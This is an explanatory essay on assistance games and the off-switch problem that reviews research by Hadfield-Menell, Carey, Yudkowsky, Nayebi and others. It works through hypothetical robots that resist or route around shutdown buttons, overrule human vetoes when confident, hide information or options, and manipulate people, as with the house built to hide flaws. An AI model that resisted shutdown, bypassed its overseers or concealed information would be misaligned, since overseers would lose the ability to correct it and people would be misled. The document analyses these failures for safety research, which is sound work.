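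A robot that is certain of U_a has zero incentive to wait for the human at best. Under Corollary 1 of the off-switch paper, waiting is optimal for such a robot if and only if the human is rational. If the breakfast robot knew that clearing the cupboard was worth 10 and expected its owner to allow it 95% of the time, waiting would be worth 9.5, so the robot would do better to go ahead without waiting. A robot that keeps learning what its owner wants therefore has less and less reason to consult her, which does no harm if she never makes a mistake.

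### Vetoes from people who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. To study less extreme cases, they use a noisily rational human, who lets the robot proceed with probability

π(U_a; β) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U_a / β))

At β = 0 she is perfectly rational. As β grows, her decision approaches a coin toss. In the cupboard example, the formula gives these results:

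| β | She allows a good clear-out | She allows a bad one | Value of waiting | Incentive to wait (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 73% | 12% | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 55% | 40% | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 52% | 45% | 0.97 | −0.03 |

This owner would have to be very unreliable before the robot did better by ignoring her, because acting alone is worth only 1. In the second hotel example, a much lower error rate is enough to make asking the worse choice. Suppose Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, so that she sometimes rejects a hotel she would like or accepts one she would dislike. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, while booking immediately is worth 40. Neth calculates that the assistant should book without asking if ε is above about 1.2%.

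Theorem 2 expresses this trade-off for a robot whose beliefs about U_a follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² 𝔼[π′(U_a)] − |μ| Pr(C)

The slope π′ measures how much her chance of allowing the action rises as its value to her rises. C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. The robot therefore gains from deferring when it is very uncertain and her decisions track her interests. It loses the most from deferring when it strongly expects to be right and she often overrules it.

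Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested how the robot's uncertainty affects its deference and usefulness in a version of the game where it receives a noisy estimate of the customer's preference. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the normal distribution and the particular formula for human error. They treat a person who errs as a rational player whose utility function is sometimes reversed. The robot then needs only five numbers: the probability p₊ that the action is good, the average value e₊ of a good action and e₋ of a bad one, and the probabilities r₊ and r₋ that she judges a good and a bad action correctly. With p₋ = 1 − p₊,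 waiting is worth

p₊ r₊ e₊ + p₋ (1 − r₋) e₋

If the breakfast robot's owner allows 90% of good clear-outs and stops 80% of bad ones, waiting for her decision is worth 6.3 − 1.2 = 5.1. On average, she blocks gains worth 0.7 and prevents losses worth 4.8, so the robot should ask rather than act at once.

The five numbers aren't always enough, although Wängberg and colleagues present this as a complete account for any beliefs and any kind of human error. Suppose a good action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, and the human allows it half the time when it is worth 1 and always when it is worth 19. The true average is 9.75, but the formula gives 7.5 because it multiplies her average success rate, 75%, by the average value, 10. The formula is exact only if her accuracy doesn't vary with the size of the gain or loss, and a noisily rational human's accuracy does.

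Neth also distinguishes between learning from a person and deferring to her. If Alice's answers are misleading 2% of the time, deferring to her is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer while being free to ignore it is worth exactly 40, because the assistant would book the hotel whatever she said. Good's theorem holds here, but it gives the assistant a reason only to listen to Alice, not to defer to her. For any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident assistant will overrule its user.

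It may be right to do so if its confidence is justified. But designers turned to uncertain robots because they couldn't write down a correct reward function, and Neth argues that specifying a correct prior over reward functions is presumably just as hard.

### Premises and proofs

The argument against manipulation and the off-switch results between them rely on five main premises about the robot and the person:

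- **The robot and the human share one reward.** If the robot's maker also rewarded it for selling tea, leading questions would pay again.
- **θ is beyond the robot's reach.** If a month of free tea could turn a coffee drinker into a tea drinker, the last step of the martingale proof would fail.
- **The robot's prior and its model of the human are right.** A robot that gives coffee no probability at all will never learn that she wants it. In the block-building game of Lazarski and Fisac, a robot with no motive to manipulate could still leave the human no way to correct it, because it misread her moves.
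- **The human knows θ and acts on it.** She also has to know enough about the world. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, when each side has private information, even robots assisting perfectly rational humans sometimes avoid shutdown.
- **The human is the only source of information about θ.** Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide.

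The last premise matters most when the human is unreliable. Suppose the breakfast robot could learn what its owner wants to keep by reading her diary. Disabling the switch and reading the diary would be worth 7, ignoring any harm the intrusion does her. Asking a perfectly rational owner would also be worth 7, but asking one with β = 10 would be worth only 4.4.

Only some of this reasoning consists of theorems. The martingale property and Good's theorem are general results about Bayesian agents. The off-switch theorems concern a single decision about a single proposed action. In the main text of the original CIRL paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state theorems about solving the game and about teaching, but none about manipulation. The claim that a CIRL robot won't manipulate people is an inference from how the game defines θ.

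*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* gives a more formal version using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show which variables affect others. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if a path of arrows runs from its action through that variable to its reward.

In the paper's example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can visit the user to have this corrected, or it can change the reward settings itself by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which maximises the reward it observes, sets the reward for both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects everything. The kind of agent CIRL describes, which the paper calls a "direct learning" agent, tries to maximise the reward the user intended.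 If it knows that the user is trustworthy, it visits her as soon as possible and then collects diamonds.

A direct learning agent cannot tamper with the intended reward function, because that function is by definition a fixed fact about the user. It might still influence the data she provides, but according to the paper's Claim 4, its only reason to do so is to make the data more informative about what she wants. This holds under three assumptions: the data affect the world only through the agent's later actions, they carry no other information about how the world will change, and the reward doesn't depend on them.

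### Changing her preferences and changing her choices

The first of these assumptions is usually false in a CIRL game, because the robot's data are the human's actions. When the owner reaches for a tin, she gives the robot evidence about θ, but she also opens the tin. So even a robot that cannot change θ may have reason to influence what she does.

Often this is harmless, as when the robot puts the beans within her reach. But suppose the robot is 95% sure that she wants coffee rather than tea, and that she is half asleep and opens the wrong tin one morning in ten. The right drink is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. If the robot leaves both tins out, she gets the right drink 90% of the time, for an average of 9. If it hides the tea, she makes coffee every time, for an average of 9.5. The robot gains half a point by hiding the tea, without changing what she likes or misreading anything she does.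 Disabling an off switch works the same way, since it takes a decision away from her without changing her preferences.

The reward function can discourage manipulation. In CIRL it depends on the robot's actions as well as on the outcome, so θ can include how much the human dislikes having things hidden from her. If the robot expected hiding the tea to lower the reward by a point, it would leave the tin where it was. This works only if the designers included such dislikes among the possible values of θ and gave them realistic probabilities.

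The motive that Claim 4 leaves in place, the desire for better information, can also cause trouble. The paper warns that an agent with this motive might forcefully interrogate the user. For example, a breakfast robot could wake its owner at five to ask what she would like at seven. Her answer would be honest, and the martingale property would not discourage the question. The robot would let her sleep only if its reward function penalized the lost sleep.

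A forum post, *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, also raises the possibility that the model can't represent manipulation at all. Since θ is the only thing hidden from the robot, the game can't include the owner's tiredness, her trust in the robot or her willingness to go along with a suggestion unless the robot can observe them directly. To include them, the designers would have to add a hidden mental state that the robot's actions can alter.

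## What happens if the robot starts with the wrong prior or reward model?

In the off-switch game, a robot may be certain that its action is worth 10 but expect its owner to veto it by mistake 5% of the time. Waiting for her decision is then worth only 9.5, so the robot acts without consulting her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves the same result for a person whose view of each option is subject to random noise.

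*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reports 1,000 simulations. In each, a robot inferred a person's values from 30 of her choices, some of them mistaken. A robot that kept only its best estimate of her values never deferred to her. Robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, even though they only approximated it.

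A robot can be certain of what its owner wants and still be wrong, so it may need an off switch even though, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark, a robot that knows exactly what she wants might seem not to need one. If the action is really worth −20 and the robot acts at once, the owner loses 20. If it had waited, she would have stopped it 95% of the time, and her average loss would have been 1. The robot expected to gain half a point by not waiting, but its decision left her 19 points worse off on average.

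### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies a robot that is unsure of θ, as in any CIRL game, and also has the wrong formula for turning θ into a reward. In each round of Carey's games, the human recommends an action and the robot decides whether to take it. The robot treats her recommendations as evidence about θ and expects her to choose the best action at least 99% of the time.

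The robot chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky route worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky route is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, independently of θ, a programmer's sign error gives the robot the formula 2 + 52θ instead. The robot does not account for this possibility.

A robot with the faulty formula believes that the risky route is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky route whatever she recommends. Her advice can change its beliefs about θ, but no belief about θ would make the safe route look better. This does no harm if θ is 0. The chance that θ is 1 and the formula is also wrong is 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%, and in that case she loses 50. Even if everything goes as well as possible the rest of the time, her expected score is

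0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × (−50) = −1.05

She would do better not to use the robot at all.

Carey then adds a point on the risky route where the human can order the robot to shut down, for a score of 0. This doesn't help, because the faulty robot compares 0 with 2 or 54 and carries on.

Hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown order does help. The human can then instruct it in advance to take the safe route and to shut down if it reaches the button. A sound robot takes the safe route and scores 1, while a faulty one takes the risky route, shuts down at the button and scores 0. The average score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

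The hard-coded button works only if the robot has to pass it, and in the next game the robot can go around it. The faulty robot thinks that she would order a shutdown only by mistake. Such a mistake is unlikely, but the detour removes the risk, so the robot takes it. This brings back the 5% chance of losing 50.

Carey tries to fix this by rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a sound robot heads for the button and shuts down, so the human always gets 0. A subtler scheme, based on Armstrong's idea of utility indifference, gives the robot exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on from the button. The robot then goes past the button, where the human can stop it, if a detour around the button would reduce its reward even slightly. But if the detour would increase its reward even slightly, perhaps because it can put the button's hardware to another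 use, the robot avoids the button.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had already listed five conditions that an AI with a shutdown button should meet. Carey's games break at least four of them:

| Condition | How it fails in Carey's games |
|---|---|
| The AI shuts down if someone presses the button | The faulty robot ignores the order unless its makers have hard-coded obedience |
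| It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button | The faulty robot takes the detour |
| It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to get someone to press it | A large payment for shutting down makes even a sound robot switch itself off |
| It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands | The detour can stand for the robot's turning itself into an agent with no button |
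| Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal | Carey doesn't list this one, but a sound robot that switches itself off for the payment seems to break it |

A year before CIRL, Soares and colleagues warned that uncertainty about values would not make an AI correctable if its makers had misdescribed how to find the right values. They imagine an AI that is supposed to maximise people's internal satisfaction and has to learn what produces it. It would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people.

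Carey chose the stakes and the error rate in his games, so they show that such a failure is possible but are little evidence of how often to expect one. He does argue that some error of this general kind is likely, and that a wrong prior or discount rate could do the same damage. People want a shutdown button for the cases in which everything else has gone wrong, and the button fails in those cases if it works only when the prior and the reward function are free of errors.

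### Obedience and missing features

Carey adapted his game from *Should Robots be Obedient?* by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017). They compared a robot that follows every order with one that infers θ from the orders and then takes the action it estimates is best. They measured the second robot's obedience (how often it follows orders) and its autonomy advantage (the extra reward it earns by choosing for itself).

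If the robot's model is correct, the advantage is never negative on average. The best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. If she isn't, it learns to correct her mistakes and obeys less over time, until it follows only the orders that were right. With a more erratic human, the robot has more mistakes to correct and gains more in the end, but it learns more slowly because her orders are weaker evidence.

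The group then gave the robot a wrong model. In their simulations, the robot had ten possible actions in each round, each with random amounts of ten features. θ was a list of ten weights for how much the human cared about each feature. The human was noisily rational, with β = 2. The robot ignored its prior and used the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ, which is the set of weights that makes her orders so far most probable.

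If the robot's list of features left out some that the human cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could earn less reward than a robot that always did as it was told. If the list included extra features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the right list, but it still outperformed the obedient robot, and in the long run its advantage over that robot reached the maximum possible.

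A missing feature can make a robot disobedient. Suppose the breakfast robot thinks that its owner cares only about caffeine. Herbal tea has none, black tea has some and coffee has the most, so the robot expects her to prefer coffee if she likes caffeine and herbal tea if she dislikes it. She orders black tea because she enjoys the taste. No weight on caffeine makes black tea the best choice, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and brings her something else. If it had a weight for taste as well, it could make sense of the order.

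It matters less if the robot misjudges how rational she is. The probability of an order depends on θ only through θ/β, so if the robot assumes a β twice as large as the true one, the weights it infers are also twice as large and its ranking of the actions stays the same. A fully Bayesian robot, though optimal when its model is correct, is more fragile here because the β it assumes also determines how heavily her orders count against its prior. The protection covers only people who are noisily rational, and Milli and colleagues accept that humans are not.

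They also propose a way for the robot to detect missing features. After a single order, a maximum-likelihood robot should nearly always agree with the human, since it has no other evidence about her. The robot can therefore obey every order for a trial period and check whether its model, given each order alone, would have led it to the same action. If it often would not have, the model is probably missing something, and the robot goes on obeying indefinitely. In the kitchen, every order for black tea would be evidence against the caffeine model. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot earned more reward than the one without this check when features were missing, and did just as well when none were.

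Carey points out that a robot can pass this test with a broken model. For example, a robot that can't tell decaf from ordinary coffee would see its owner order "coffee" every evening, just as it predicted. After the trial, it would start serving her the ordinary kind. If the two actions it confused were shutting down and carrying on, it might ignore shutdown orders permanently.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience. They also think giving a robot too many features is far better than giving it too few.

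### When there is nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, has a more general objection to relying on uncertainty, which Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out. If an AI defers to people because they know something it doesn't, it would do even better to learn what they know and then stop deferring.

Suppose an AI considers three goals equally likely to be the right one. Pursuing the right goal is worth 10 and pursuing a wrong one is worth 0. A compromise between two goals is worth 6 if either of them is right. Humans know the right goal but are less capable, so without the AI they would achieve 7. The AI is pursuing the first goal when it sees its programmers walking towards the off switch. It concludes that the first goal is wrong and that the other two are equally likely. Its options are then worth:

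- continue with the first goal: 0
- pick one of the other two: 5
- pursue a compromise between them: 6
- shut down and leave things to the humans: 7
- avoid being shut down, study the humans until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal: nearly 10

Without the last option, the AI would shut down willingly, even though it is more capable than the humans. The last option removes its reason to shut down. An AI that can foresee how much it will learn has a motive to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.

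If one of the three goals is the right one, the humans gain from this, because they get nearly 10 instead of 7. But if what they want isn't on the list, the AI settles on whichever candidate best fits the evidence, and their protests can't move it any further. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI, programmed to optimise human preferences, that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't quite sure which colour that is. The AI would have good reason to ask people about colours, but it would have no reason to listen if they said they didn't want paperclips.

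Yudkowsky argues that it would be self-defeating for designers to keep the AI uncertain by making the right goal impossible to learn. The AI defers to humans only if it believes that their behaviour depends on which goal is right, and in that case it can learn the goal by watching them. If it believed that their behaviour was unrelated to the right goal, it would have no reason to defer. It would average over the goals it couldn't tell apart and pursue the average as if it were a fixed objective. He expects the same problem one level up, where the AI would resist attempts to replace its prior.

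Yudkowsky grants that a prior that reliably led to the right values would leave little to solve, since people could build an AI with that prior and let it learn. The dispute is therefore about whether anyone can write one. In Carey's example a programmer makes a mistake, but Yudkowsky claims that even a flawless program would go wrong, because every prior that people currently know how to write down would lead the AI to the wrong values. According to Arbital, nobody had made a formal proposal by 2017 that survived scrutiny.

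Deference can also fail when the true preferences are on the robot's list, as in Neth's example of Alice and the hotel. In general, the assistant does better to book without asking if

ε / (1 − ε) > L / G

Here ε is the chance of a misleading answer, L is the expected loss that a correct veto would prevent, and G is the expected gain that a mistaken veto would block. The threshold of about 1.2% given earlier was for a booking worth between −10 and 90 to her, where L is 0.5 and G is 40.5. If the range is −1 to 99, L falls to 0.005, G rises to about 49, and the threshold drops to about 0.01%.

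The assistant's makers could try to program it to believe that people never give misleading answers. Neth replies that the assistant would then do badly at tasks that require an accurate understanding of human psychology, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. He also thinks misleading answers are common, since people lie about their preferences, even to themselves.

In a more worrying case, which Neth borrows from Russell, an AI has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI's prior makes it confident enough that people won't mind, it will carry out the plan without asking.

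Neth presents this as a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that an AI will be beneficial. Strong assumptions, such as perfect access to human preferences, make proofs possible but may not hold for real systems, while weak assumptions hold more widely but prove little. Benavoli and colleagues answer a related criticism, that exact Bayesian updating is too hard to compute. In their simulations, approximate methods did much better than ignoring uncertainty. These results support building robots that track their uncertainty, but they don't prove that such robots will be beneficial.

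### Wider priors and simpler safeguards

Supporters of assistance games can reply that these robots are not uncertain enough. A wider prior would fix Carey's example. Suppose that, in the game without a button, the faulty robot is 99% sure of the wrong formula and gives the correct one a probability of 1%. It also expects the human to recommend the wrong route once in 200 times. She recommends the safe route. Either the correct formula holds and θ is 1, which had a prior probability of 0.5%, or she has made a mistake, which also had a probability of about 0.5%, so the robot now considers the two explanations equally likely. The risky route is worth −50 under the first and about 28 on average under the second. Its overall average is −11, so the robot takes the safe route.

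The designers have to think of the right formula, or something close to it, before they can give it that 1%. Carey objects that a robot would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that Bayesian reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. The designers would have to use shortcuts that are free of bugs.

Carey would rather have a small shutdown module with code simple enough for people to verify rigorously. The rest of the system should be unable to override the module and should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it, and some small incentive to keep it. All this should hold even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is badly wrong. Carey thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL. His detour games suggest that the hard part is removing the incentive to get around the module.

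Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference an objective in its own right, so that it no longer depends on what the robot is unsure about. His agent has five separate objectives, in order of priority:

1. wait for the human's decision
2. keep the off switch working
3. say only what is true
4. avoid large or irreversible side effects
5. do the task

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five objectives, with weights far enough apart that the task can never outweigh the first four. The first objective gives +1 for waiting and −1 for acting at once or switching itself off. Suppose the task reward can't exceed 10, and the first objective has a weight of 43 and the task a weight of 1. The robot from the start of this section, which is certain that its action is worth 10, then scores 43 + 9.5 = 52.5 on these two objectives if it waits and −43 + 10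 = −33 if it acts, so it waits however confident it is.

This handles Carey's sign error well, as long as the error is in the task reward. A robot that is wrong about the task still waits, because the task reward is too small to matter. But a sign error in the first objective would make the robot bypass the human every time. Nayebi proves that when an agent has learned its objectives imperfectly, the chance of a violation in a single round is at most proportional to the sum of the errors in its objectives and its planning. However, the error in its objectives is measured as the largest error in any situation, so the bound is useful only if the agent is nearly right everywhere.

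His theorem for many rounds is also limited because it requires gaps between the weights that grow with the sum of all the weights and with the discount factor. No weights can satisfy this requirement unless the discount factor is below 1/9. A reward in the next round would then count for less than a ninth of the same reward now, which is rare in real tasks.

Always waiting can also be bad for the human. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the corrigibility conditions and still leave her worse off. To rule this out, he uses a result from Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023), which defines a variant of corrigibility called shutdown instructability and shows that it prevents harm to the user. In Nayebi's version, avoiding harm depends largely on the human, who has to stop the agent whenever she should expect its action to be worse than shutting down. Shutting down must also not be harmful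 on average.

Benavoli and colleagues also rank shutdown above the task, but they use a strict ordering instead of weights. They give each option one score for obeying the shutdown instruction and another for the task, and the robot compares the task scores only if the shutdown scores are equal. With weights, a robot that gets a bonus of 100 for obeying a shutdown order will obey if it would otherwise finish one task worth 30, but will refuse if it could finish four such tasks, worth 120 in total. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed for the robot to refuse, and an infinite bonus would make the differences between tasks too small to matter, so the robot couldn't choose among them.

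They would build this ordering in because a robot might not learn it from examples. If most of its training examples showed people who wanted it to keep running, but omitted their instructions, it would learn to keep running. They admit that a strict ordering is awkward for vaguer rules such as "do not kill", which is much less clear than "shut down when told". A robot that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive, since every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident.

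Benavoli and colleagues' other proposal is to let the robot's owner say that she can't rank two options, and to have the robot learn a separate utility function for each thing she values. Suppose she values both the taste of coffee and a good night's sleep, and has no fixed rate of exchange between them. If the robot makes her choose between coffee and herbal tea after dinner, she may choose coffee one evening and tea the next. This is rational, but a robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat her as error-prone. If it is also certain what that function is, it will stop deferring to her. They prove that under their proposal, if she is rational, no option is better for the robot than deferring to her. If she does make mistakes and the robot is certain of her values, it still bypasses her.

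Neither proposal settles what a robot would do about its shutdown button over time. Benavoli and colleagues leave that question open, but mention that a robot might accept a loss now to manipulate the button later.

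## What happens if the human makes mistakes or cannot see everything?

A robot can have a sound prior and the right formula for the reward and still misread the person it is watching. In 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group in Berkeley, ran a colloquium series co-hosted by the Future of Humanity Institute. After a talk on how CIRL could make a robot willing to be switched off, participants described three cases, all with a fixed θ, where CIRL fails even though the robot's model of the world is correct and its prior gives the best reward function some probability.

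### Misreading what people do

People's choices are sometimes cyclic. Suppose the breakfast robot's owner chooses juice over coffee, coffee over tea, and tea over juice. When offered all three, she chooses juice, coffee and tea in the ratio 1:2:3. The robot assigns equal probability to two hypotheses about what the drinks are worth to her. Juice is worth 0 under both, while coffee and tea are worth 10 and 5 under θ₀, and 5 and 10 under θ₁. One point is deducted if the robot offers all three drinks.

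The robot assumes she will take the best drink on offer. Offering coffee and tea is then worth 10 under either hypothesis, compared with 9 for offering everything and 7.5 on average for a pair that includes juice. So it offers coffee and tea, she takes coffee, and it concludes θ₀ is true. If it had offered all three, she would have taken tea half the time and coffee only a third of the time. If it had offered juice and coffee, she would have taken juice, which neither hypothesis can explain. The robot never sees this because it offers her the one choice in which she appears to prefer coffee consistently.

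In another case, a person wants to solve a mathematical puzzle but can't do it without a hint. The robot could solve it, and may know that she will get stuck. But it has to interpret her as an optimal player, and an optimal player who wanted to solve the puzzle would solve it. When she gives up, the robot infers that she never wanted the solution. If giving a hint reduces the reward even slightly, the robot will never give one.

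The remaining case comes closest to manipulation. A robot builds a house, and the human either approves it or has it torn down. If the robot builds honestly, the house is flawless 80% of the time, and the human can see any flaws. The robot can also build in a way that hides every flaw. A rejected house is worth 0, and an approved house that was built honestly is worth 10. The robot doesn't know how the human feels about being manipulated. An approved house that was built to hide flaws is worth −100 if she hates being manipulated (θ₀) and 11 if she thinks it is wonderful (θ₁).

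The colloquium participants took the manipulative house to be the robot's best choice, but for a single house their numbers support this only if the robot already leans heavily towards θ₁. An honest house is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot expects an optimal human to approve the manipulative house under θ₁, for 11, and to reject it under θ₀, for 0. If p is its prior probability for θ₁, manipulation wins only if

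11p > 8, or p > 8/11 ≈ 0.73

At even odds the manipulative house is worth 5.5, so the robot builds honestly.

A robot that will build several houses has a further reason to try manipulation, because it expects to learn θ from her verdict. If θ₀ and θ₁ are equally likely, it loses an average of 2.5 points on one manipulative house. If she approves, it can earn 3 extra points on every later house, an expected gain of 1.5 points per house before it knows her verdict. The experiment is therefore worthwhile if at least two more houses will follow. But the real human can't see the flaws, so she approves either way. The robot takes her approval as proof of θ₁ and hides the flaws in every later house. If θ₀ is true, she loses 100 points on each of them.

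These failures have a common cause. The robot interprets the human's actions as the moves of an optimal player, even where its own model of the world predicts that she will play differently. Its belief changes according to

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · πᴴ(a | s, b; θ)

where πᴴ is the policy it attributes to her. As Lazarski and Fisac note, the update depends on that entire policy as well as on the action the robot sees. An optimal human approves a manipulative house with probability 1 under θ₁ and 0 under θ₀, so her approval settles the matter. The real human approves it with probability 1 under both, so her approval should teach the robot nothing.

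Anyone who knew how the human really behaves could predict that the robot's credence in θ₁ would rise from 0.5 to 1. If the robot's model were correct, the martingale property would rule out such a predictable rise. A participant in the discussion of *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning* objects that no consistent Bayesian agent would steer its own learning in this way.

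Smaller errors do less damage. If the human is slightly biased, or noisily rational as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed in the off-switch game, the robot's estimate still moves towards the right θ. For larger errors, the natural fix is for the robot to estimate θ and the human's psychology together. A house-building robot that considered that the human might be unable to see the flaws would not treat her approval as proof that the house was sound.

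### Preferences or irrationality?

Estimating both at once has a problem that more data cannot solve. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is a planner that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her habits, biases and limits. The robot observes her policy π and looks for a pair with p(R) = π.

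Mindermann and Armstrong give the robot every advantage by assuming that it already knows exactly what she would do in every situation. Even so, every possible reward function fits. For any R there is a planner that ignores R and outputs π. If the owner drinks coffee every morning, the robot can explain it in several ways:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Coffee | She mostly picks what she likes, with a few ordinary biases |
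| Nothing at all | She follows a fixed routine that has nothing to do with her wants |
| To do exactly what she does, whatever that is | She always picks the best action |
| To do anything except what she does | She always picks the worst action |
| The exact opposite of what the first row describes | She has the first row's planner in reverse |

Watching the person in more environments doesn't help the robot choose between these explanations, because each one already predicts her behaviour in every environment. Watching an optimal person in enough different environments does reduce the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found in inverse reinforcement learning.

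Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. Running the planner p on the reward function R yields the human's policy π, so no explanation of her behaviour can be much shorter than the policy. Absurd explanations such as "she wants to do whatever she does" are barely longer, because they require only the policy and a line or two of code. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds almost nothing to the length, so a robot that chooses the simplest explanation can't even tell whether its owner likes or dislikes coffee.

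Mindermann and Armstrong argue that a sensible explanation has to be longer because it must state how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would need thousands of such details. Which of them count as biases also varies between cultures, and even for one person from day to day. This argument is informal, and they present it as a conjecture. They prove their results about the absurd explanations, but the proofs assume a programming language in which a few basic operations are short to write.

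The robot can do badly if it chooses the wrong one of these explanations. For any policy it adopts, there is a reward function that fits everything it has seen and under which that policy has at least half the maximum possible regret.

Programs have nevertheless inferred the preferences of irrational agents. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) discusses one that inferred simulated diners' tastes from their routes past vegetarian cafés, doughnut shops and noodle shops. Some diners were noisily rational. A nearby doughnut shop could divert the others from their plans, and only some of them foresaw this weakness. Each of these three types came in two versions, one that knew which restaurants were open and one that was unsure. The program succeeded because it had to consider only these six kinds of diner, none of which aimed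 at bad meals. Even then, it could sometimes conclude only that a diner either chose very erratically or didn't foresee its own weakness.

People also judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these from behaviour alone. CIRL makes a normative assumption too when it assumes that the human plays optimally. Every method needs such an assumption, so the theorem isn't an argument against making one, but it does mean that a robot can't discover from behaviour alone that its assumption is wrong.

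The same framework can define manipulation while keeping θ fixed. An agent manipulates someone if it pushes her into situations where her policy does very badly by her own reward function. The house with hidden flaws is an example if θ₀ is true, because she approves something she should reject. But applying the definition depends on how well the robot explains her behavior. If it has concluded that she wants to do whatever she does, her regret under that explanation is zero in every situation, and nothing the robot does to her counts as manipulation.

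### When the assistant hides things

The house-building example also differs from CIRL because the human can't see the flaws, whereas both players in a CIRL game see the whole state of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies what an ideal assistant does when each side sees only part of the world.

A partially observable assistance game (POAG) has all the parts of a CIRL game, including a static θ that only the human knows. It also has a set of possible observations for each player, Ωᴴ and Ωᴬ, where A stands for the assistant, and a distribution

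O(oᴴ, oᴬ | s′, aᴴ, aᴬ)

that gives the probability of each pair of observations after a round. Because it depends on both actions, each player can affect what the other sees. Solving a POAG is as hard as solving a decentralized POMDP, the general problem that CIRL simplifies.

Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if the assistant had another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward that would have given the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone who saw it could reproduce the other by discarding details or adding noise, without knowing anything else about the world. For example, the breakfast robot interferes if it puts the milk away with the use-by date facing the back of the fridge when it could have faced the date to the front with nothing else changed.

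An assistant that shares the human's goals often has no reason to hide information from her, since Good's theorem shows that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. In one example, an assistant installs software on a remote machine that keeps no log, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't. If the assistant switches logging on, she runs the experiment only after a successful installation, for an average of 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore switches logging on, even though the log reveals its own failures.

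But Emmons and colleagues found three reasons for an optimal assistant to interfere.

An assistant may hide information from a human because it knows something she doesn't. For example, a human asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, which lets programs run on Nvidia's graphics chips. Only the assistant can see which versions are compatible with her other software, and it can influence her choice only by removing versions from the list. If four versions are available and two are compatible, she has an even chance of picking a compatible one from the full list. If the assistant removes the incompatible ones, she always succeeds. In this game, every optimal pair of policies for the human and the assistant involves interfering with what she sees.

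An assistant is trying to learn the preferences of a human who is choosing between two computers on a cluster. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about which company made the CPU. Both machines available today use CPUs. If she takes her favourite, she earns 1 point and the assistant learns nothing about whether she prefers GPUs or CPUs. Later, it has to choose between a GPU and a CPU machine for her, with 10 points at stake. If it considers both preferences equally likely, it will earn 5 points on average, for a total of 6.

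The assistant could instead label one of today's machines as a GPU machine. Her choice would reveal her main preference. She would get her favourite CPU only half the time, but the assistant would earn the full 10 later, for a total of 10.5. It could also ask her, but Emmons and colleagues consider assistants that make so many decisions that constant questions would be a burden.

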